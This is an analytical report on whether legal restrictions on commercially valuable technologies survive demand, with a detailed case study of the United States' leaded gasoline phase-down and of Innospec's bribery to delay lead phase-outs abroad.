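# Restrictions on Valuable Technologies That Held Despite Commercial Demand

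## The claim that demand defeats restrictions, and how to test it

Governments sometimes restrict a technology that firms profit from and customers still want to buy. They have placed legal limits on leaded gasoline, asbestos, ozone-depleting chemicals and, in Germany, nuclear power, each time over opposition from people with a lot of money at stake. Some such limits last for decades, while others collapse. Canada banned margarine in 1886, largely at the urging of the dairy industry, and abandoned the ban in 1949. In the 1990s, the United States tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad, but it spread anyway through software distributed over the internet. Both examples come from a list of failed and successful bans that the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg compiled in *Differential Technology Development*.

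Many people who write about technology argue that restrictions on a technology normally fail if it is valuable enough. They expect governments to lift the restrictions, firms and customers to evade them, or lawmakers never to impose them. This claim rests on demand pull, the idea that commercial demand determines which technologies people develop and use. If the claim is right, a campaign for a restriction can delay a technology but achieve little else.

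### From a theory of invention to a claim about bans

Demand pull began as a theory about where inventions come from. Its best-known advocate, the economist Jacob Schmookler, was arguing against scholars who thought new technology grows more or less automatically out of existing knowledge. *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (Schmookler, 1962) argues that this view cannot explain why an invention often arrives long after the knowledge it needs, or why only some of the inventions that a body of knowledge makes possible ever appear. Schmookler explained both mainly by expected cost and profit. His evidence came from American railroads, where patents rose and fell with investment for about a century. Railroad stock prices, adjusted for inflation, reached their all-time high in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. Because patents usually changed direction a little later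 than investment, Schmookler doubted that waves of invention had caused the waves of building.

Schmookler followed with a wider test in his book *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). The economist F. M. Scherer summarized its main result in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (1982): across as many as 23 industries, the more an industry invested, the more patents inventors took out on machinery and equipment for it. Differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92 percent of the variation in patents, and the relationship was close to proportional.

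In *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) reviewed studies of innovation in firms that others were citing as proof that demand governs innovation, and judged many of the studies' conclusions invalid. Most of the studies defined "demand" so broadly that it included influences an economist would classify differently. They also addressed different questions using different material, so their findings did not support a single conclusion. Mowery and Rosenberg did not deny that demand matters, but they objected to the exclusive attention to it when the supply of knowledge and technique is just as crucial.

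Scherer's own retest, which covered 443 large American corporations and 245 manufacturing industries, gave similar results. Investment explained only 54 percent of the variation in patents on machinery and equipment, and the best measure of demand explained about 20 percent of the variation in patents on industrial materials. Across the industries where inventions originate, sales alone explained 24 percent of the variation in patents, and accounting for the richness of each industry's knowledge base raised that to 81 percent. More recently, Hötte's *Demand-pull and technology-push* (2022) studied 307 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012 and reported results favoring technology push. By then few scholars still used demand pull as a model in its own right. *Pushes and Pulls* (2013), a history of the idea, reports that researchers folded it into models with several causes, after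 which it dropped out of the literature.

So the academic theory is weaker than the popular claim that grew out of it, and better data would not fully close the gap between them. Schmookler and the critics were explaining how much people invent. To conclude from their work that demand defeats bans, one has to assume that buyers want a particular technology, when they often want the job it does. Railroad patents, investment and stock prices, for example, all went into long decline after about 1910. Schmookler attributed this to the rise of highway transport, which led investors and inventors to turn to more profitable fields. People still wanted to move themselves and their goods. By the same reasoning, a ban that closes the market for one product ought to make it more profitable to invent a replacement, in which case demand would help the ban hold.

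### The technology completion conjecture

The claim also has roots in philosophy. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technology completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide. The reasoning is that neglecting a capability only delays it. A capability that nobody funds may still arrive by an indirect route, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Sandberg puts it as the idea that if something is doable, somebody will eventually do it, and one of his examples shows how long that can take. Charles Babbage envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and most of the machine existed by 1991.

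Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach with any amount of effort. Or some important capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research in general continues, for example because research on that technology is permanently banned everywhere.

Most of the restrictions in this report limit the sale and use of technologies that already exist. Chemists knew how to make tetraethyl lead, the compound that refiners added to gasoline to stop it igniting too early in the engine, long before any country banned it from cars, and they still do. Bostrom says explicitly that obtaining a capability does not mean that people will use it in a particular way, or at all. The conjecture could therefore be true even if restrictions on use lasted for centuries. Restrictions on use are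 also easier to enforce, because a single laboratory can complete a technology, while a market needs factories and many customers, which are easier for an inspector to find. Sandberg notes that research and commerce are more sensitive to bans than technologies themselves, since researchers and businesses usually work in the open and have a lot to lose from breaking the law.

### A strong form and a weak form

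*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is the boldest recent statement of the claim. Its three writers have a stake in the claim, and the essay was published by a company that works on automating jobs. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers "will only delay the inevitable". Its evidence includes Britain's early nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated by taking designs abroad, and the American attempt to control encryption.

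The strong form of this claim is that no restriction on a commercially valuable technology lasts. One clear counterexample refutes it, provided that its defenders say how long a restriction must hold to count as lasting. Without a time limit, no counterexample could refute it, because a ban that has held for fifty years could still fall later.

The weak form of the claim is that the more valuable a technology is, the more likely a restriction on it is to fail. No single case can refute this, just as one healthy old smoker doesn't refute the link between smoking and disease. Testing it requires comparing how often restrictions fail when the technology is very valuable and when it is not. Sandberg's position is close to this one. In his review, bans tend to fail when people have strong incentives to get the technology, when it is cheap and easy to hide, or when many parties have a say. They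 can work when few people want the technology or when it needs large, visible infrastructure.

The weak form also has a plausible mechanism. *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker, 1983) models politics as a contest between groups that pay taxes and groups that receive subsidies. In the model, when a policy has a higher deadweight cost, meaning a loss to some people that is nobody else's gain, taxpayers push harder against it and recipients push less hard for it. Becker was writing about taxes and subsidies, but if firms and customers under a ban behave like his taxpayers, bans with higher deadweight costs should attract more determined opposition.

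Barnett and colleagues do not really hold the strong form either. They grant that a technology is easy to constrain when a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price, and they include restrictions on nuclear power here, since coal, gas and hydroelectric plants also produce electricity. They accept human cloning as an apparent counterexample but reply that it would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. This leaves a narrower claim, that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages that nothing else provides. Their main example, nuclear weapons, is less one-sided than they suggest. Sandberg counts it among the more successful attempts at control, because materials and key components were hard to get even after the basic secrets were known.

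The narrower claim is more believable but harder to test. If researchers respond to each restriction that held by deciding that the technology was not so valuable after all, the claim becomes true by definition. They can prevent this by defining "held" and "valuable" before looking at how the cases came out.

### What counts as holding, and what counts as value

A restriction held if it was a legal limit that stayed in force, and that people obeyed, through at least one serious attempt to lift or weaken it. Serious attempts include a lawsuit that could have voided the rule, a bill with real support in a legislature, and a government's own proposal to relax the limit. Age alone is not enough, because a rule that nobody has challenged may have lasted only because nobody cares about it. Sandberg notes that the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has wide support, but also that interest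 in such weapons appears low. The protocol is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a restriction meets strong demand. A restriction counts as a success only if we can name the attempt at reversal that it survived.

A restriction can hold even if some people break it. Sandberg observes that none of the bans in his review was watertight, but if holding required perfect compliance, laws against theft would have failed too. A national ban can also hold at home while production or sales move abroad, which economists call leakage. Leakage can undo much of the good a ban was meant to do, so it should be recorded, but separately from repeal.

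Value needs more care, because people usually quote sales. The forgone value is what society or a firm loses by doing without a technology, after switching to the best substitute. It excludes any benefit the ban brings by preventing harm. Suppose a buyer pays 100 for a product, and the best substitute does the same job for 102. If the government bans the product, the forgone value is 2, although sales were 100. If there were no substitute and the buyer would have paid up to 150 for the product, the forgone value would be 50, with the same sales.

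The size of the loss also depends on whose loss is counted. A manufacturer that made a profit of 15 on each sale, and that cannot make the substitute, loses the whole 15. If the seller of the substitute also makes 15 on each sale, that profit has only moved from one company's shareholders to another's, and society as a whole loses just the extra 2 that the buyer pays. An industry can therefore fight hard against a restriction that costs the country very little. This difference also affects which version of the claim is worth testing. If "commercially valuable" means that a lot of people were buying, a restriction that held despite large sales refutes the strong form. To challenge the claim made by Barnett and colleagues, a restriction would have to hold despite a large forgone value.

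Six conditions might explain why some restrictions held. Evidence of harm may become so strong that opponents can no longer dispute the reason for the restriction. Slow phasing gives firms time to adjust, either through a phase-down, which lowers the permitted amount in steps, or a phase-out, which ends use by a set date. Compensation, such as money, tradable rights, extra time or relief from liabilities, makes those who lose from the restriction less inclined to fight it. A cheap substitute means that little value is lost by giving up the technology. In a divided industry, some firms stand to gain from the restriction, often because they sell the substitute. They lobby against the incumbents, the firms already earning money from the restricted technology. Finally, steps that are hard to undo, such as dismantling a plant, make it harder to return to the technology.

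These conditions can affect one another. A good substitute tends to divide an industry, since somebody has to make it, and a long phase-out gives inventors time to find a substitute. Where several conditions occur together, it may be impossible to tell which of them made the restriction hold.

### Why the failures have to be in the sample

Studying only restrictions that held cannot show how often restrictions hold, or whether a feature they share helped them last.

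To judge whether a cheap substitute helps a restriction hold, we need to count the failures as well as the successes. Suppose 10 of 100 restrictions held, and 8 of those 10 concerned a technology with a cheap substitute. If 72 of the 90 failures also had a cheap substitute, restrictions held in 8 of 80 cases with a substitute and 2 of 20 without one. Both rates are 10 percent, so the substitute made no difference. If the same 10 restrictions held but only 9 of the failures had a substitute, restrictions held in 8 of 17 cases with one and 2 of 83 without, and the substitute looks very important.

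The same mistake is possible in the other direction. In The Technium's *The Futility of Prohibition*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly looked for large-scale bans on technologies over the past 1,000 years, found about 40, and concluded that "prohibitions are in effect postponements". His chart of how long the bans lasted appears to show them getting shorter as technology speeds up, but it includes only bans that had ended. A ban that began ten years before he drew the chart could appear on it only if it ended within those ten years. Recent bans would therefore look short even if most of them were going to last for centuries.

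Selection was also a problem in the demand-pull literature, where Mowery and Rosenberg faulted some studies for choosing cases by the outcome they were trying to explain. The same problem limits what we can learn from surveys of technological restraint, such as AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* and the work of the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, when their purpose is to collect examples of restraint.

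The lasting restrictions on lead, asbestos, ozone-depleting chemicals and German nuclear power therefore need to be compared with similar ones that courts overturned or governments abandoned. The closest comparisons are the most useful because they hold much else constant, as with two attempts to ban the same material in the same country, or two countries that both decided to give up nuclear power but later diverged. These are still a few well-known cases, not a random sample, so they can refute the strong form of the claim and suggest what helps a restriction survive, but they cannot show how often restrictions succeed.

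They also cannot test the part of the claim about restrictions that lawmakers never impose. If legislators only take on industries that are already in decline or have a replacement ready to sell, then the restrictions on record were the easy ones from the start, and demand acts mainly by keeping harder ones from being passed.

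## Leaded gasoline in the United States, 1921 to 1996

The United States restricted leaded gasoline twice. In May 1925, after the lead additive had killed workers at three plants, its makers stopped selling it, but they resumed within about a year. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began issuing rules that cut the lead in gasoline step by step, and those rules survived lawsuits and a White House review that almost everyone expected to weaken them. Because the product and the country were the same both times, comparing the two restrictions helps show what a restriction needs to last.

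### Why refiners added lead

A gasoline engine gets more work out of each gallon if it squeezes the mixture of fuel and air harder before the spark plug fires. If it squeezes the mixture too hard, the fuel burns in a sudden burst, which drivers hear as a knock and which can damage the engine. According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), a verbatim record, Charles Kettering, who directed research at General Motors (GM), told a federal conference in May 1925 that cars were getting only about 5 percent of the energy out of gasoline. He said that engines with higher compression could improve on that by at least half with a fuel that didn't knock.

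Kettering's laboratory tried one additive after another. Iodine stopped the knock at a concentration of about 3 percent and aniline at 2 percent, but neither was available in large enough quantities. On December 9, 1921, as Kovarik (2005) recounts in *Ethyl*, the laboratory discovered that tetraethyl lead worked at about one-thirteenth of 1 percent. A penny's worth was enough to treat a gallon. In 1923 Thomas Midgley, who led the search, calculated that the company could capture a fifth of the gasoline market and make three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell the additive, much of which DuPont manufactured.

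Midgley's figure was a forecast of profit. The country's loss from forgoing lead depended on the available substitutes, which were disputed. Midgley told chemists in April 1925 that scientists knew of nothing else that would do the job. A month later, Kettering said that alcohols and some other fuels also allowed high compression without a knock, but that the great bulk of American gasoline was of a different kind. Kovarik argues that the executives knew of workable alternatives and denied it to protect their profits. Nobody at the conference estimated what the alternatives would have cost. The loss was probably larger then than it would have been in the 1970s, because one of the main refining processes that later replaced lead did not yet exist commercially.

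### The suspension of 1925

Scientists warned about the additive before it went on sale in February 1923. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) quotes an October 1922 letter in which the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health" from lead dust on busy streets. The Surgeon General then asked DuPont's chairman whether anyone had considered the risk to the public. Midgley replied that they had considered it seriously but had no experimental data.

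In late October 1924, five workers died at a Standard Oil plant in Bayway, New Jersey. Another 35 of the 49 workers there had hallucinations, tremors and other symptoms of severe lead poisoning. Reporters soon learned of earlier deaths at DuPont's plant in New Jersey and GM's in Dayton, Ohio. New York City, Philadelphia and several other cities and states banned the sale of leaded gasoline.

The companies already had a government study to cite. GM had paid the federal Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust from leaded fuel. After two revisions, the contract required the bureau to get Ethyl's approval before publishing anything. The bureau released its favorable preliminary findings the day after the fifth Bayway worker died. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, and other public-health scientists criticized the experiments and their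 funding.

Ethyl suspended sales on May 5, 1925, and the conference met two weeks later. The Surgeon General told the delegates that no federal law gave his service authority over the product, and that any restrictions were up to the states and cities. Labor representatives wanted sales to stop until someone showed that the fuel was safe. Ethyl's representative Frank Howard, who called the additive an "apparent gift of God", replied that only proof of harm could justify giving it up. A draft resolution called for distribution to stop while a committee of experts investigated. Ethyl objected to the conference making that demand, and the delegates settled for endorsing the company's decision to suspend sales temporarily.

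The experts examined 252 men in Ohio and at two industrial plants. Among drivers, and among garage workers and men who handled gasoline, they compared those exposed to leaded gasoline with those who were not. They also examined 61 workers from industries with a known lead hazard, to check that their methods could detect poisoning. The examining doctors did not know which men had used leaded fuel. The two groups of drivers had practically the same amount of lead in their feces. Exposed garage workers had somewhat more than unexposed ones, but none had recognizable lead poisoning. In January 1926 the Surgeon General's committee (1926) reported that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, if proper regulations controlled its distribution and use. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-ethyl Lead Investigation* offered the states a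 uniform set of such rules instead of a ban.

The committee acknowledged that it had studied few people over a short time, typically about two years, and warned that wider use might create hazards it had not seen. It asked for the investigation to continue. All of its subjects were adult men, so the study could not have found the effects on children that mattered most fifty years later.

Production had stopped for a little over nine months. Between 1930 and 1976, about 90 percent of American gasoline contained lead. This recovery is weak evidence that commercial demand defeats legal limits, because no national limit existed. The seller had chosen to stop and was free to resume. The city and state bans did have legal force, and according to Rosner and Markowitz, New York City's lasted more than three years, well beyond the committee's report.

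### What people knew about the danger

In *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (2003), an economic history of the later rules, Newell and Rogers write that refiners used lead because it was cheap and "people were ignorant of the dangers of lead emissions". If that were the whole explanation, the first restriction would have failed only because people didn't know the dangers, and the second would have succeeded once scientists understood them.

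The record from the 1920s contradicts the remark as it stands. Everyone at the 1925 conference who spoke about lead's toxicity accepted that lead was a poison, and Hamilton reminded them that it acted slowly and cumulatively and seldom produced striking symptoms. A month earlier, Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded fuel would be in nearly universal use "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes his speech, which the New York Times covered at the time.

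The remark is fair in a narrower sense, since nobody in 1925 had measured how small doses of lead from exhaust affected children's intelligence or adults' blood pressure. People knew the exhaust might be dangerous but not how dangerous, and the companies persuaded officials to allow sales because harm had not been proven.

Later generations forgot the 1920s debates over leaded gasoline. Kovarik reports that when companies and regulators went to court over lead in 1974, none of the lawyers knew about those debates. When Chicago banned leaded gasoline in 1984, the New York Times called the ordinance the first of its kind, although the paper had reported on earlier bans.

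### The rules of 1973

Two things changed before the government tried again. First, the Clean Air Act of 1970 let EPA restrict a fuel additive if its emissions endangered public health or significantly impaired emission-control equipment. Congress later reworded the health test. By 1985, EPA could act if the pollution "may be reasonably anticipated to endanger the public health", according to *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), EPA's own study of the later limits. This test was much easier to meet than Howard's demand for proof of harm.

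The second change was the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system that breaks down several pollutants. Carmakers began fitting converters with the 1975 models to meet emission limits. Lead ruins converters, so leaded fuel would now damage GM's new cars. GM also had less reason to defend the additive because it had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, as had Standard Oil.

EPA issued two sets of rules in 1973. One required all but small gas stations to sell unleaded gasoline from July 1974, using narrower nozzles that fitted the new cars. The other limited the amount of lead in gasoline to protect health. The evidence for the second set was still thin. Participants recall in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* that when EPA first proposed a health-based limit, in February 1972, few published studies supported it, and the official who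 drafted it had trouble finding scientists who would defend it in public. EPA went ahead because it interpreted the law as not requiring irrefutable evidence, and the restriction lasted.

The industry fought the rules with forecasts as well as lawsuits. Phillips Petroleum estimated that making unleaded gasoline would take an extra 300,000 to 600,000 barrels of crude oil a day and $8 billion to $15 billion of investment in refineries. *There They Go Again*, which Cochran wrote for the Environmental Defense Fund, collected this and similar forecasts from 1973 and 1974 newspapers. The Fund later took EPA's side over lead. EPA suspended enforcement of the limits on lead content in February 1975, during the lawsuits, and resumed it in 1976 after a court upheld the rules. Further adjustments delayed the first binding limits on refineries until October 1979.

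The 1979 limits applied to the average lead content of all the gasoline a refinery made, leaded and unleaded together. Large refiners could use an average of 0.8 grams of lead per gallon at first and 0.5 grams a year later, while the smallest could use up to 2.65. Averaging rewarded refiners for making more unleaded. If half of a large refiner's gasoline was unleaded, the 0.5-gram limit allowed one gram in each leaded gallon, and if three-quarters was unleaded, it allowed two grams. But as more drivers bought new cars, refiners could put more lead into the gasoline they sold to everyone else.

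Meanwhile, the new cars made the policy harder to reverse. Each one needed unleaded gasoline for as long as it was driven, and by the mid-1980s almost 100 million such vehicles were on the road. Restoring lead to all gasoline would have ruined their catalytic converters.

### The review that tightened the rules

In August 1981 the Reagan White House, which had promised businesses relief from regulation, announced that it would review the limits on lead in gasoline. Makers of lead additives and small refiners were asking for relief. The additive makers argued that the rules were unnecessary because lead was disappearing anyway. EPA published a proposal in February 1982 and withdrew it in August, according to the list of rulemakings in EPA's *Prohibition on Gasoline Containing Lead or Lead Additives for Highway Use* (1996). In October the agency issued stricter rules.

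The new rules limited lead to 1.1 grams per gallon, counting only leaded gasoline, so a refiner could no longer put more lead in its leaded gasoline by selling more unleaded. They also narrowed the definition of a small refinery and ended the special treatment of small refineries by mid-1983.

In *Leading the Charge*, Loeb gives two reasons why refiners who had opposed regulation of lead since the 1920s changed their minds just when they seemed about to win. The public was firmly against loosening the rules, and some refiners had already invested in equipment for making high-octane gasoline without lead. Newell and Rogers similarly report that almost the whole industry at first wanted the limits removed, but several large firms realized they would be better off keeping them and ending the exemptions for small refineries.

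Large refiners that had already bought the equipment had reason to want the limits kept and the exemptions ended. If the government lifted the limits, they could not get their money back, and they would face small competitors that had bought nothing and could go on raising octane cheaply with lead. Ending the exemptions while keeping the limits would make those competitors pay too. The exemptions had eased the original rules for small firms, but they also gave large firms a grievance against them.

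It is hard to say how much this split mattered compared with the evidence of harm. In 1982 the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) released striking new evidence about lead's effects on health, and officials inside EPA, public-health experts and environmental groups all opposed loosening the limits. Both accounts present the split as important, but neither can show what would have happened without the new evidence. They do show that the rules partly caused the split. Earlier limits had led large refiners to invest, which gave them a reason to defend the limits.

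Small refiners challenged the new rules in the D.C. Circuit in *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1983), and Exxon, Texaco and two environmental groups were among those that intervened. The small refiners won only a little more time to meet some deadlines. By then the limits had survived a court challenge in the 1970s, a review by a government that wanted to relax them, and this second lawsuit.

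### How refiners traded lead

The 1982 rules also let refiners trade. One refinery could exceed the lead limit if it and another refinery together averaged no more than the limit over the quarter. At first, large refineries could trade only with large ones and small with small, but from July 1983 any refinery could trade with any other.

Suppose refinery A makes 100 million gallons of leaded gasoline in a quarter, with 0.7 grams of lead per gallon. The limit of 1.1 grams per gallon allows it 110 million grams. It uses 70 million and can sell the rights to the other 40 million. Refinery B makes 50 million gallons at 1.9 grams per gallon, so it uses 95 million grams but is allowed only 55 million. At one cent a gram, B pays A $400,000 for the rights to the 40 million grams it lacks. Together they have used 165 million grams in 150 million gallons, an average of 1.1 grams per gallon.

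The trade is worthwhile if it costs B more than one cent to use one less gram of lead and costs A less than one cent. If the costs are two cents and half a cent, B would spend $800,000 to meet the limit alone, while A can make the same reduction for $200,000. Trading saves $600,000 without changing the total amount of lead in gasoline.

Small refineries usually had higher costs because they lacked the equipment to replace lost octane, and they mostly bought rights rather than sold them. They were probably better off than under a uniform limit with no trading, although their payments went to larger competitors. Loeb notes that supporters of trading had promoted it as regulatory relief. It also solved a political problem, because the White House could offer that relief while tightening the limits. Trading in a way compensated both sides, since small refiners could comply more cheaply and firms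 with spare rights could sell them, at no direct cost to taxpayers.

Refiners took to trading quickly. In the second quarter of 1984, about 73 percent of them took part, and they traded about 14 percent of all the lead in use. By the second quarter of 1987, they were trading more than 50 percent of it. In 1985 EPA also let refiners bank rights by using less lead than the rules allowed and saving the difference for 1986 or 1987. It expected them to bank between 7.0 billion and 9.1 billion grams and cut their costs by $173 million to $226 million. They banked 10.6 billion grams. The price of rights rose from less than a cent a gram before banking to between two and five cents, because refiners could now use them when lead would be scarcer.

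Refineries could make up the lost octane through isomerization, which rearranges molecules in gasoline. Kerr and Newell (2001), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, followed 378 refineries from 1971 to 1995 and found that they were more likely to install the process when lead limits were tighter. A small unit cost about $2.6 million in 1986, a modest sum for the industry. Trading lead rights widened the gap in adoption between refineries with low and high costs. Those with low costs had more reason to invest because they could sell the rights they freed up, while those with high costs could buy rights instead.

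EPA had not expected hundreds of businesses, mostly large service stations, to join the system by mixing alcohol into leaded gasoline. This lowered the lead in each gallon and earned them rights they could sell. By early 1986, about 600 of these blenders were filing reports, compared with about 250 ordinary refineries, and the reports were full of errors. Some refiners also cheated by claiming rights for gasoline they had never made. EPA proposed $17.8 million in penalties through 1986 and more than $54 million in 1987, after it started auditing suspect firms. The flexibility of the rules led to these problems, but lead use still fell sharply.

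### Why some drivers kept buying leaded gasoline

Some drivers also undermined the rules. In a 1983 survey, EPA found that owners had put leaded gasoline into about 15.5 percent of the vehicles that needed unleaded, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. As a result, lead use was falling more slowly than EPA had predicted in 1982.

Unleaded gasoline cost about seven cents a gallon more than leaded at the pump, but less than two cents more to make. Schwartz and colleagues concluded that most of the gap came from how stations set prices. Stations may have advertised cheap leaded fuel to attract customers, or charged more for unleaded because its buyers were less likely to shop around.

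The gap helps explain why leaded gasoline remained popular when it was worth so little to the country. Leaded fuel corroded exhaust systems and fouled spark plugs, and EPA estimated that removing most of the lead would save about $17 a year in maintenance on a car driven 10,000 miles. If the car got 20 miles to the gallon, its owner would pay $35 a year more for unleaded at a seven-cent difference, but only $10 more at two cents. Leaded gasoline therefore looked like a bargain at pump prices, but drivers would have been better off with unleaded if prices had reflected the real cost of making the fuel, even before counting any harm to health.

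### Blood tests and the case for 0.1 grams

By the early 1980s EPA had much better evidence that lead from gasoline was getting into people's blood. The main source was the second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which measured blood lead in a large representative sample of Americans in the late 1970s. Average blood lead fell over those years as refiners used less lead. It also rose each summer, when people drove more, and fell each winter. The relationship between gasoline lead and blood lead remained after researchers adjusted for income, nutrition and other sources of lead. In separate experiments, researchers altered the isotopes in gasoline lead so they could trace it in people's blood, and reached similar conclusions. On average, gasoline accounted for about half of the lead in Americans' blood during the 1970s. Most of the rest came from sources such as paint, factories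 and the solder in food cans.

EPA used this evidence to study a limit of 0.1 grams per leaded gallon. It first considered reaching the limit in 1988, but the benefits exceeded the costs by so much that it proposed January 1986 instead. To estimate the costs, Schwartz and colleagues used a computer model that finds the cheapest way for refineries to meet demand. They ran it with the old and new limits and took the difference in cost. They then estimated several kinds of benefits. The table gives their figures for 1986.

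| Effect in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---:|
| Children's medical care and extra schooling | 600 |
| Less pollution from damaged converters | 222 |
| Vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Fuel economy | 187 |
| **Benefits before blood-pressure effects** | **1,924** |
| Adult blood pressure | 5,897 |
| **All benefits** | **7,821** |
| **Refining costs** | **608** |

(The first four figures do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

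The figure for children is conservative. The rule would keep about 172,000 children below the CDC's threshold for follow-up testing in 1986, and the figure counts about $900 in medical care and $2,600 in extra teaching for each of them. It leaves out any permanent damage, and any benefit to children who would have been below the threshold anyway. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a 2022 review, says that researchers now know of no safe level of lead.

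The blood-pressure figure is much less certain. It relied on two very recent studies, and most of it came from valuing about 5,000 avoided deaths a year at $1 million each. EPA left it out when deciding on the rule, but this did not change the decision because the other benefits were already about three times the costs. Savings on maintenance and fuel alone were about $1.1 billion, compared with $608 million in refining costs.

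Leaded gasoline is therefore clear evidence against the strong claim that no restriction on a commercially valuable technology lasts. Refiners and drivers wanted the fuel and its makers fought for it, but the limits held. It is much weaker evidence about the narrower claim of Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, which concerns technologies whose advantages nothing else can provide, because by 1985 refiners could replace lead's octane boost for less than two cents a gallon.

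EPA lowered the limit to 0.5 grams a gallon on July 1, 1985, and to 0.1 grams on January 1, 1986. Most refiners now accepted the reasons for removing lead, though some thought the timetable was too fast. The only opponents left in the industry were additive makers and small refineries. EPA did not lower the limit to zero because some older engines seemed to need a little lead to protect their valves. GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, says EPA put the necessary amount at 0.04 to 0.07 grams a gallon.

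### How much the limits added

New cars would have reduced the use of lead even if EPA had never limited what refineries put in gasoline. Newell and Rogers, citing an internal EPA estimate, attribute about 36 percent of the reduction between 1979 and 1988, more than half a million tons of lead, to the refinery limits. By 1981 lead use had fallen to a level that new cars alone would not have reached until about 1987.

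Regulation also drove the other 64 percent. Carmakers fitted converters to meet emission limits, drivers of new cars bought unleaded gasoline because the cars had converters, and EPA rules ensured that unleaded gasoline was on sale. The 36 percent is what the refinery limits added to a change that other regulations had already started.

Children's blood lead had fallen by 70 percent by the time the phase-down ended, according to EPA (1996). The reduction of lead in gasoline was probably the largest single cause, but lead from other sources was also declining, so the phase-down cannot explain the whole drop.

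In 1990, Congress passed a complete ban on leaded gasoline for highway vehicles, effective January 1, 1996. Refiners had used about 200,000 tons of lead in 1973 but used less than 2,000 in 1995, when leaded fuel made up only 0.6 percent of gasoline sales. All but one of the refiners still making leaded gasoline in 1995 had stopped by the time EPA wrote the ban into its regulations. The last one was producing it for off-road uses, which remained legal because the ban did not cover aircraft, racing cars, boats or farm machinery.

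## Leaded fuel in other countries and in aircraft

Algeria used up its last leaded gasoline in July 2021, 25 years after the United States banned the fuel for highway vehicles. Small airplanes in the United States still burn leaded fuel. By the 1990s any government could read the American evidence on lead's effects on children, so a lack of evidence does not explain why leaded fuel lasted so long in either case.

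### The countries that stopped last

Americans and Europeans had mostly stopped using leaded gasoline in their cars by 2000, and China and India had stopped using it by 2002. In the early 2000s, 117 countries still used it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* (2021).

Lead was no longer hard to replace. The 1999 *Implementer's Guide to Phasing Out Lead in Gasoline*, which EPA produced with the US foreign aid agency, estimated the extra cost to refiners at half a cent to two cents a liter, or about two to eight cents a gallon. The upper figure was several times the cost to American refiners in 1985, but drivers would still save more than that on maintenance.

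The guide names uncertainty among policymakers as one of the most important obstacles. Many governments had already decided to remove lead but didn't know what would replace it, what that would cost, or how the change would affect refineries and older cars. Two misconceptions made them more cautious. One was that older engines would be damaged without lead, although on the road this affected a negligible share of vehicles. The other was that only cars with catalytic converters could run on unleaded gasoline, which seemed to justify keeping lead where few cars had converters. EPA added that organizations with an interest in selling leaded gasoline had promoted some of these myths.

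### Innospec's bribes

By 2001 the additive had only one major manufacturer, Innospec, which was called Octel until 2006 and had headquarters in the United States and Britain. Its four main customers from about 2000 were Iran, South Africa, Venezuela and Indonesia, according to the Court of Appeal's *Serious Fraud Office v Papachristos & Anor* (2014). The business was very profitable but had a limited future, so the company stood to make a lot of money from each year that one of these countries delayed switching to unleaded fuel.

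Indonesia had planned to stop using leaded fuel in 2000. Peeples (2014), reporting for the Huffington Post, quoted an internal Innospec note that said this had not happened "for a number of reasons", and that the company had since sold the country 28,390 tons of the lead additive for $277 million. One reason was bribery. Innospec paid commissions to an Indonesian agent, who passed some of the money to officials. According to the Stanford FCPA Clearinghouse, a database of foreign bribery cases, the bribes began as early as 2000 and continued until 2005, when Indonesia no longer needed the additive.

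In Iraq, Innospec first paid kickbacks to win contracts under the UN Oil for Food Program, and inflated its prices by about 10 percent to cover them. It later bribed oil ministry officials directly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Innospec Inc. Pleads Guilty to FCPA Charges and Defrauding the United Nations* describes a $150,000 payment in 2006 to stop Iraq from approving the competing product MMT, a manganese compound that also raises octane. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (2010) quoted an agent's warning that without such payments "our business will stop and we will lose the market".

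Innospec paid about $6.3 million in bribes across the two countries and promised another $2.9 million. The contracts brought in $176.7 million, of which $60.1 million was profit. In March 2010 the company pleaded guilty in American and British courts and agreed to pay a total of $40.2 million, less than its profit on the contracts. The British judge called the British share of the penalty "wholly inadequate" but did not want to bankrupt the company, according to The Independent's *British chemical firm Innospec fined for Indonesia bribes*.

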